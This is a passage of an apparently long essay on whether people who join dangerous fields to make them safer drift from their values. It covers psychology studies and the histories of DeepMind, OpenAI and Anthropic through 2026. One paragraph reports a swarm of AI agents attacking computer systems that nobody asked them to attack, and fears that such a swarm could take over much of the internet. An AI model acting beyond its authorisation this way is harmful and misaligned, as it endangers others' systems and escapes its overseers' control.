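Bardi and colleagues suggest that socialisation depends on how much of a person's life changes at once. A police recruit still goes home to the same family and friends, and can spend the evening pursuing values the job has no room for. A migrant's job, home, language and acquaintances all change together. Three groups that differed in many other ways are not enough to establish this, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the wartime scientists at Los Alamos were probably more like the migrants than the police, because they moved to a closed town and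 could not discuss their work with anyone outside. Gusterson was probably also more like the migrants when he moved to Livermore and found his fear of the bomb fading.

Attitudes to particular questions may also shift more easily than basic values. Bardi and colleagues cite research on engineering students who began with much the same opinions as students of the arts and social sciences but became more punitive towards criminals during their degrees. Many opinions that matter in a dangerous field, such as whether a weapon needs another test, are attitudes of this kind. A scientist could reverse several of them and still get the same score on Schwartz's list.

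Another reason not to take much comfort from the police and the students is that they suited their new settings, so they had little need to change. Someone who joins a weapons laboratory to restrain it suits it badly from the first day, and must tolerate the mismatch, change or leave. No study described here followed people who deliberately chose a bad fit.

### Conscripts

Armies openly try to change their recruits, so they are a good place to look for socialisation. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2012) studied German men who had to choose between military and civilian service after leaving school. Jackson told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Does The Military Make The Man*, that such research is hard because people who choose an experience usually differ beforehand from those who do not. According to *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, the men who chose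 the military had already been less agreeable (less considerate and friendly), less anxious and less open to new experience at school than those who chose civilian service.

After training, the soldiers were less agreeable than a comparison group of men who had not served, and the difference was still there five years later. The army had attracted less agreeable men and apparently kept them that way.

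Other traits changed in much the same way among soldiers and the civilian comparison group. The researchers therefore concluded, in a passage the British Psychological Society quotes, that the maturity people credit to military training may really come from being a young adult. Most biographies of scientists have no comparison group to guard against this kind of mistake. Agreeableness is also a trait rather than a value, and a brusque person may still care a great deal about civilians. Time reported the researchers' warning that the data came only from German men, in a country that then had conscription.

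### Law students who meant to serve the public

Of the groups researchers have followed in large numbers, law students are the closest to people who enter a dangerous field to shape it, because many say at the start that they want to use the profession to do good. In *From Idealists to Hired Guns?*, Bliss (2018) reviews surveys of law students going back to the 1970s. In one, 70 per cent of students entering Harvard Law School preferred a public-interest career, but by the third year only 2 per cent planned to take a public-interest job. Researchers call this change in career plans "public interest drift", and it may or may not reflect a change in the students' values.

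Erlanger and Klegon (1978), in *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, measured both. In the summer of 1973, before classes began, they sent a questionnaire to students admitted to the University of Wisconsin's law school. They sent a very similar one in the spring of 1975. They had complete answers from 136 people, all of them white because few others had responded.

| | 1973 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
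| "Lawyers should be trend setters in working toward social change" (average, 1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Free or cheap work for people who cannot pay is a professional duty (average, 1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Chance to do such work is definitely not important in choosing a job | 28% | 56% |
| Would like a job with some element of social reform in five years' time | 49% | 36% |

The students' opinions about what lawyers ought to do hardly changed, but far fewer of them still planned to act on those opinions. Erlanger and Klegon thought the job market might explain more of this than the teaching did. One strong student who still expressed an interest in reform told them, "I'll take whatever job I can get!" The researchers expected only 5 to 15 per cent of the class to be in public-interest jobs five years after graduating. But they had no comparison group of young people outside law school,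 and the country's politics were also changing in those years.

The evidence on whether money explains why people change their plans is mixed. The State Bar of California's *Public Interest Drift* reports on a 2019 survey that included 416 students who said they had entered law school intending to work in the public interest. Of these, 49 per cent had changed their plans, as had 57 per cent of those in their third year or later. Among the students who had changed their plans, 71 per cent gave their student debt as a reason. Newman and Copeland's *Does "Public Interest Drift" Exacerbate the "Justice Gap"?* adds that the median debt was $140,000 among students who changed their plans and $100,000 among those who did not.

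Yet when the State Bar's analysts allowed for other factors, debt made a moderate difference. They estimated that a student with no law school debt had a 39 per cent chance of drifting, and one who owed $125,000 a 49 per cent chance. The gap was much wider for internships, with an estimated 27 per cent chance for students who had interned at a public-interest organisation and 61 per cent for those who had not. The most committed students were presumably the most likely to seek such internships, so this could be self-selection again, although students in focus groups said they could not afford to work unpaid for a summer. The survey also asked people to recall what they had wanted at the start, and those who had changed course may have remembered it differently from those who had not.

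Earlier studies, which Bliss reviews, repeatedly found only a weak link between debt and choice of job, and some researchers suspect that students cite debt afterwards to justify their choices. But in an experiment at New York University by the economist Erica Field, students were more likely to take public-interest jobs if the university waived their tuition at the start than if it promised to pay off their loans later in return for the same kind of work. Being in debt seems to have influenced them separately from how much the debt would eventually cost them.

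Bliss spent five years interviewing and observing students at one elite law school, and summarised the results for a general audience in The Practice's *Drifting Law Students* (2018). Of the 66 students in the study, 18 said in their first year that they wanted a public-interest job, but by their second year had taken internships at large firms, where they planned to begin their careers. Bliss found little sign that such students had never meant it and had claimed noble motives because it looked good, as sceptics had argued. Several went through something like an identity crisis when they had to decide whether to upload their résumés for the firms to see.

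At the end of their first year of classes, the law students still called themselves public-interest lawyers and still thought badly of corporate law. But large firms recruit early in the second year, while public-interest employers may not make offers until the third year or later. Applying to the firms was easy, and the students saw it as a sensible precaution. One described the firms as trains coming by and was afraid of being left behind.

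Interviewing with the firms changed the students more. They had to explain repeatedly why they wanted to do commercial work, and some began to wonder whether they believed their own answers. They also liked the recruiters more than they had expected. By the spring most had accepted offers and said they would return to public-interest work after a few years, but many were ashamed. A survey from the 1980s had found that students in this position quickly came to think less of public-interest law, which eased their guilt, but Bliss's students distrusted their own excuses. One said the argument that even companies deserve a defence was "probably just a justification for myself".

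For these 18 students, conduct changed well before values did, if their values changed at all. Their case resembles constrained conduct, although the constraints were mild because nobody ordered them to apply and most of their options remained open. It may be more accurate to say that they cared about the public interest but had never had to decide how much security they would give up for it. A questionnaire cannot easily measure that, because ticking a box requires no sacrifice. Bliss studied one school with a liberal reputation and did not follow the students through their careers, so his study does not show how many went back. Any who stayed at their firms for twenty years might seem to a biographer to have lost their ideals at law school.

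### What holding office does

All the studies so far compare people who chose different paths, or the same people at different times. To isolate the effect of a job, researchers would ideally assign it by lottery. Close elections approximate this, because a candidate who wins by a few votes is probably much like one who loses by a few.

Enemark and colleagues used this method in Zambia. They recruited politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election and had them play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favors. The winners reciprocated more than the losers. Since the two groups should have been alike before the vote, the most likely explanation is that holding office changed how the winners behaved.

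The games could not show whether the winners had learned reciprocity from corrupt exchanges or legitimate ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that office had corrupted them. Bribery depends on reciprocity, because the official who takes the money has to deliver something in return. But legislators also rely on it when they trade votes to pass a useful law, as do representatives who look after voters in the hope of their support. Politicians who never returned favours might be less corrupt, but they would also get less done.

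The results also cannot show that the winners' values changed. Someone who has worked among politicians may return favours out of habit, or because he has learned that people remember whether he does. Comparing winners with losers also does not establish whether winning made people more reciprocal or losing made them less so. Still, this is the best causal evidence that holding a position of influence changes how a person behaves, and reciprocity could matter to an adviser. Officials who consult a scientist are doing that scientist a favour, and a scientist who has become readier to return favours may find it harder to embarrass them. This is conjecture, because nobody has run the experiment on advisers.

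### Do people talk themselves into it?

Theodore Taylor took a job designing bombs and then told his mother that bomb designers were the world's peacemakers. A well-known psychological explanation for such behavior is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term from the 1950s for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. He proposed that people who have acted against their beliefs often relieve this discomfort by changing the beliefs.

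In the most famous test, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks and then told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The experimenters paid some of them $1 for this and others $20. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas those paid $1 needed another reason and found it by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

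Later experiments varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus, a ban the researchers assumed they opposed. Students who felt free to refuse shifted further towards supporting the ban than those who felt they had to write. This fitted the theory, since people who are ordered to argue for something can put it down to the order instead of changing their minds. But the experiment had only 30 students, 10 in each group.

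In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, most laboratories told students that their university was considering higher tuition fees. Some students had to write in favour of the increase, some could choose whether to, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Students who had argued for higher fees ended up less opposed to them than those in the neutral group, and being free to refuse made no significant difference.

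Supporters of the theory replied that the experiment had not really taken away anyone's freedom. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students told to write still rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms remind participants that they are free to leave. They also reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who had argued for higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more.

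The replicators accepted in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that these were reasons for caution. But they found nine earlier experiments in which the supposedly unfree participants had felt even freer, and the researchers had still reported results in favour of the theory. They also argued that the link between feeling free and changing one's mind could have a separate cause, because students who already held strong opinions may have been both less likely to change them and less likely to feel free while writing against them. Finally, they listed about a hundred older experiments, most of which had fewer than 20 people in each group, so few that a large difference could easily arise by chance.

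The classic theory predicts that an employee who defends the organisation under orders will keep his own opinion more easily than one who volunteers. The replication did not support this prediction. It suggests that arguing for a position moves people towards it whether or not they chose to argue for it, either because of dissonance or because people who look for good arguments are likely to find some.

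The effect also has limits. The students gave their opinions soon after writing, about a policy they had probably not thought much about, and the experiment does not show whether the shift lasted a week. James Thomson prepared the government's case for the Vietnam War but kept doubting it. Bliss's students rehearsed their reasons for joining a firm in interview after interview, but most remained unconvinced. Taylor may well have persuaded himself, but the experiments cannot show that he did, or that what he told his mother caused his enthusiasm rather than resulted from it.

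### When people have a stake in the answer

People justify what they have already done, but a stake in the outcome can affect their judgement earlier, while they are still reading the evidence. The biologists who decided that gene splicing was safe were suspected of this because some of them were founding companies at the time.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on self-serving bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of participants the papers from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement, which affected how much money they took home. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for getting close.

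Everyone read the same papers. When participants knew their roles before reading, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,500 higher, on average, than those playing the driver. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. This suggests that people who already had a side noticed and remembered the facts that favoured it. They had no reason to lie, since a biased prediction cost them money.

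Warning people about this bias did not remove it, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Making them list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, cutting the gap in one experiment from about $21,800 to about $4,700. Babcock and Loewenstein also described a survey that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which neighbouring districts were comparable to their own. The unions chose districts with higher teacher pay than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

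The participants in these experiments had both a role to play and money to gain, so the results don't show how much bias money alone would produce. A scientist employed by a weapons laboratory or a company has both too, as do their colleagues. The experiments involved only a few dollars and a role that lasted an afternoon. A salary and twenty years of work would probably have at least as much effect, though experts may also have better habits for checking their own conclusions. This bias can produce convenient changes of belief like those in the earlier cases, even in someone whose values have not changed.

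### How many effective altruists stay

Effective altruists have tried to count how many of them lose interest, partly because some choose careers in dangerous fields on the assumption that they will still care in twenty years. Joey's *Empirical data on value drift* covers 38people Joey had known in the movement around 2013. Some had organised much of their lives around it, and others gave it about a tenth of their time or money. Five years later, roughly two in five of the first group and three in five of the second had drifted away. Peter Hurford (2019) used the movement's surveys to estimate that about 60 per cent of members stay for four or five years.

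These figures are rough. One person chose the 38 people and judged from a distance who had drifted, and people who have left a movement seldom fill in its surveys. The figures also measure involvement rather than values. Someone who stops attending meetings because of a new baby counts as a loss, as does someone who leaves because the movement's values have changed. Turnover at AI companies is ambiguous in the same way. The difference between Joey's two groups fits the idea that strong initial commitment protects people from drifting, but the groups are so small that it could be chance.

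### Which explanations have support

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation for why people in an institution think alike. Studies found it among police recruits, students, migrants and conscripts, in one case months before the course began. The evidence for a gap between what people value and what they do is almost as strong. In the one study that measured both before and after, the law students' plans changed much more than their opinions, and Bliss's interviews show how that can happen.

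There is strong experimental evidence that having a stake in a question biases how people interpret information about it, and that arguing for a position shifts people's opinions towards it. The weakness in both cases is that the experiments lasted hours, while careers last decades. There is also good evidence that holding office changes behaviour, but it comes from one country and covers only one habit.

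The evidence that people are socialised into new basic values is weaker. Studies found this clearly only among people who had moved to another country, and the lasting change in conscripts was in a personality trait rather than a basic value. The studies of ordinary training were too short to rule out slow change, and the police study was also too small. The claim that people justify only what they have freely chosen to do was not supported in its largest test. None of this research supports the idea that a few months in a new job will replace a person's values. These researchers have not yet studied whether twenty years can do so in someone who joined in order to resist.

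## 2010 to 2026: founders who started AI companies to make AI safe

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down their purposes early on, so it is easier to check whether they kept to them than it is for most of the physicists. They also had more power than earlier insiders such as Rotblat, whose only option was to leave Los Alamos. A founder can write the company's rules and follow them as far as investors allow.

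### DeepMind and military work

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports, the founders made Google agree, as conditions of the sale, to set up an ethics board and to bar military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never named the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down.

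In June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The next month DeepMind's three founders signed a public pledge to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses it had ruled out. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

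The stated reason is a belief about the world, and Hassabis may well hold it. But a Google executive who disagreed would also have had good reason to sign. The terms of the 2014 sale are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had objected to all military work or only to some of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses, and that all four gradually reversed this position between 2024 and 2026. The timing suggests a common cause, either shared pressure or a shared view of the world, rather than four companies changing their minds independently.

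### OpenAI in public and in private

OpenAI began partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and their co-founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

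Some of the founders' private intentions differed from their public ones from the start. Within a month of OpenAI's founding, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed.

Many of these exchanges are public because Musk sued in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of turning to moneymaking behind his back. The trial evidence included diary entries, as well as the hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes described in Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

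In the autumn of 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company because they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Musk wanted to control the company. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI, and that Musk's terms could allow him to become a dictator. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

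Historians seldom have an insider's diary like the one Brockman kept in those months. He wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later, "it was a lie". He also asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively from the diary, in which Brockman was thinking through a dispute, and that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company.

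These notes, written two years after OpenAI was founded and more than a year before it had a commercial arm, show both conscience and ambition. At least one founder had mixed motives early on, which is evidence against the simple story that idealists came into money and then changed. Nobody can say how much each motive mattered in 2015.

The trial did not settle whether anyone had broken a promise. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits. Musk said he would appeal. According to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Altman and the other co-founders maintained that he had known of their plans all along.

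Musk left OpenAI in early 2018. That April, OpenAI published a charter promising that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has never invoked the clause. It probably never had to, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, and Anthropic's founders had left because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders.

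In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023. The nonprofit's board still had the final say, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. An outside law firm later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the episode reveals little about anyone's views on risk. It does show that the board, despite its full legal authority, could not enforce its decision against the employees and the main investor.

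OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, ArcaMax reports, and converted to a more conventional for-profit company in 2025, with the nonprofit keeping formal control. A change in beliefs explains part of this history, since the founders learned that the work would cost billions, and turnover explains another part, since most of the founding team had left by the end of 2024. It is hard to judge whether the remaining founders care less about safety than they did in 2015. Brockman's diary is little help because it isn't evidence of his views after the year he wrote it.

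### Anthropic's promise to pause

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that Dario Amodei and Altman had also fallen out personally.

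At first Anthropic tried not to speed up the field. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public for about a year. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Some early supporters believed, after talking with Dario Amodei, that Anthropic would never release a model better than its rivals' best. Employees have since described this as the company's strategy at the time, not a promise, and no public document establishes which it was. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as outperforming its competitors.

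The pause commitment, by contrast, was in writing. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling". This was a tripwire, a condition, set in advance, under which a company promises to stop. A footnote added that even if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company stressed that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The first version of the policy did allow looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

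Anthropic made smaller changes before the large one. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, it decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The company argued each time that the old rule had been badly designed. That may be true, but the second change also made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first applied its stricter safeguards.

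On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks the entire industry needs, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

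Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

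### Keeping the aim and dropping the promise

A founder who wants to reduce the danger from AI may promise to pause because he thinks a pause would help. If he later concludes that it would not, he may drop the promise for the same reason he made it, which counts here as a change in belief.

The best evidence that this happened at Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining the company. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had never wanted careful companies to slow down alone while others raced ahead. He could cite a 2023 text that recommended an escape clause for that case. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

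He also described how the promise had affected the company's judgement. Everyone knew that declaring a model too dangerous could force a pause that would badly damage the business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think that anyone had made an unreasonable call. This is the same self-serving bias found in the bargaining experiments, though he was trying to resist it. His remedy was to remove the penalty so that staff could assess the danger honestly. That would probably improve the assessments, but it also means that a finding of danger no longer obliges the company to stop.

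Other people had relied on the promise. One critic, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Karnofsky, who argued for dropping the commitments, had not been at the company when it made them and so had not given his own word. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, which gave him a large financial interest in the outcome.

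The founders' sincerity cannot settle the dispute, because a founder whose aims are intact and one whose aims have drifted would both find the arguments of February 2026 persuasive. Odysseus has himself tied up because he knows he will later want to be free and will have what seem to him good reasons. The ropes are useless if the crew untie him whenever his reasons sound convincing. Similarly, the promise could have shown which kind of founder Anthropic had only if the company had kept it when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

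### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic did keep an expensive promise that same week. It had been supplying Claude to the American military under terms that barred using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Dario Amodei refused, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

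Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

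This refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's leaders still hold some of the values they professed, because they could have avoided the penalty by giving in. But that evidence has limits. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough, and better models might remove that objection. The refusal also won the company admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Finally, the values at stake were civil liberties and restraint in war, and a company could defend both and still build AI too fast.

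### Amodei's calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

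He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He still thought the pause others had called for in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote that studying the models of that time would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

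In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit on self-improving AI. The limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

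Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the call to slow down came from the leading company, while allowing that Amodei's concern might be genuine. A limit on every company hurts the leader least, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". To his credit, his beliefs changed in response to events that he named and others could examine. But he opposed slowing down while Anthropic was catching up and favoured it once Anthropic was ahead, so his beliefs have changed along with his company's interests.

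On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. George Church, who had signed the warning about mirror life, also signed. Such a varied group probably agreed about Anthropic for different reasons, and a signature is not evidence about a founder's motives. But the central charge accurately describes Anthropic's conduct, since the company both warns about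 self-improving AI and works towards it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and was trying to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei had explained the idea in his November essay. Whenever recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in it. He admitted "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence on the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

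### The race argument, step by step

Every founder in this history used some version of the race argument, which depends on four premises. The first is that someone will build the technology whatever the newcomer does. The second is that this other builder would be less careful. The third is that the newcomer has a real chance of leading the field, or at least of influencing whoever does, and will still be careful once there. The fourth is that joining the race will not speed it up so much that the harm outweighs the benefit.

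A little arithmetic shows how the premises interact. Suppose that without the newcomer the risk of catastrophe is *r*. The newcomer has a chance *w* of ending up in the lead, in which case the risk is *s*. If a rival still leads, the extra competition has raised the risk to *r′*. Joining makes the world safer only if

*w* × (*r′* − *s*) > *r′* − *r*

The left side is the newcomer's chance of leading multiplied by its advantage in safety. The right side is the harm from adding a competitor. With invented figures of 20 per cent for *r*, 10 per cent for *s* and a one-in-three chance of leading, joining helps as long as competition raises the rivals' risk to no more than 25 per cent. If competition also makes the newcomer less careful, so that *s* rises to 16 per cent, the limit falls to 22 per cent.

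The argument for entering a dangerous field to shape it was reasonable for the physicists of 1939, who faced a dangerous rival, had no prospect of an agreement with him, and could not have made a race much worse by joining. It is weaker when the newcomer is only slightly more careful than the rest, or when its arrival makes the others hurry. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race even while it was deliberately holding back its own model.

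All the competitors can believe the argument at once because each has a different rival in mind. Altman and Musk feared Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and Musk, who thought OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, started xAI in 2023. American executives in general worry about China. Founders also know their own intentions but judge rivals by their actions, which usually look worse. Only one company can be the most careful, so most of those that think they are must be wrong, but every company except the least careful can truthfully point to a less careful rival. Each new company also strengthens the first premise for the next, because it is one more developer that will go ahead regardless.

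Whether the companies could escape the race by agreement depends on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, every side would prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. Karnofsky thought in February 2026 that the situation was worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If most of the leaders would stop provided the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Axios reported that Hassabis backed it too. Public support is easy to give, but it is some evidence that the leaders are more willing to slow down together than Karnofsky had supposed.

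Several kinds of evidence could refute the argument. Rotblat gave it up when he learned that Germany had no bomb project, and Alibek did so after inspecting the abandoned American sites. No AI executive can expect a similar discovery, because the rivals are real and publish their results. But an independent assessment could show that a company is no more careful than its competitors. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, although this was only one of its categories. Internal records could show that a company's releases had made rivals hurry. A company would also refute its own argument if it gained a clear lead and did not use it to slow down.

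Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince him, and the people who would have to be convinced have the most to lose from stopping.

### What private papers might settle

The founders' values may have drifted at all three companies, but the public record does not establish that they did at any of them. The founders still say they are worried about catastrophe. Amodei's warnings have grown more urgent, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about "existential risks to humanity". Any drift would have to be in how much the founders weigh that concern against winning, which cannot be judged from their public statements. It is equally hard to rule out that they kept their values but are not free to act on them. An executive who privately wanted to stop would face pressure from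 investors, competitors and employees who own shares, and might make public statements much like Amodei's.

Changes in who works at a company are easier to see. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company now has more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

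The evidence about the companies is also uneven. A lawsuit forced OpenAI's founders to hand over their diaries and messages, but no court has made the founders of DeepMind or Anthropic do the same. OpenAI's founders may look more calculating than the others partly because outsiders have read their private writing.

### Two scientists who became worried late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research that all these companies depend on, but neither entered the field to make it safe. In a 2015 New Yorker article, Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he carried on, Hinton replied, in words that echo Oppenheimer's, that he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

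Hinton had worked for Google since 2013 and left in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the call for a pause that March. He later wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, and suspected that wanting to feel good about his work had kept him from taking them seriously.

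Hinton and Bengio both say they changed their minds about how soon the danger might arrive, much as Adamala changed hers about mirror life. They had less to lose by doing so than a founder would, because Hinton was at the end of his career, Bengio had a university post, and neither had a company to close. They could still be wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same advances and dismissed the fear of extinction as preposterous.

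## 2021 to 2026: employees who stayed, objected, left or were dismissed

Most employees who worry about what their company is building have more to lose than Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google. They are much younger, hold much of their wealth in company shares, and would have to look for their next job in the same small industry. They can object, leave or carry on, but unlike founders, they cannot rewrite the company's rules. Since 2024, an unusual number have explained their choice in public.

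### The people who left OpenAI in 2024

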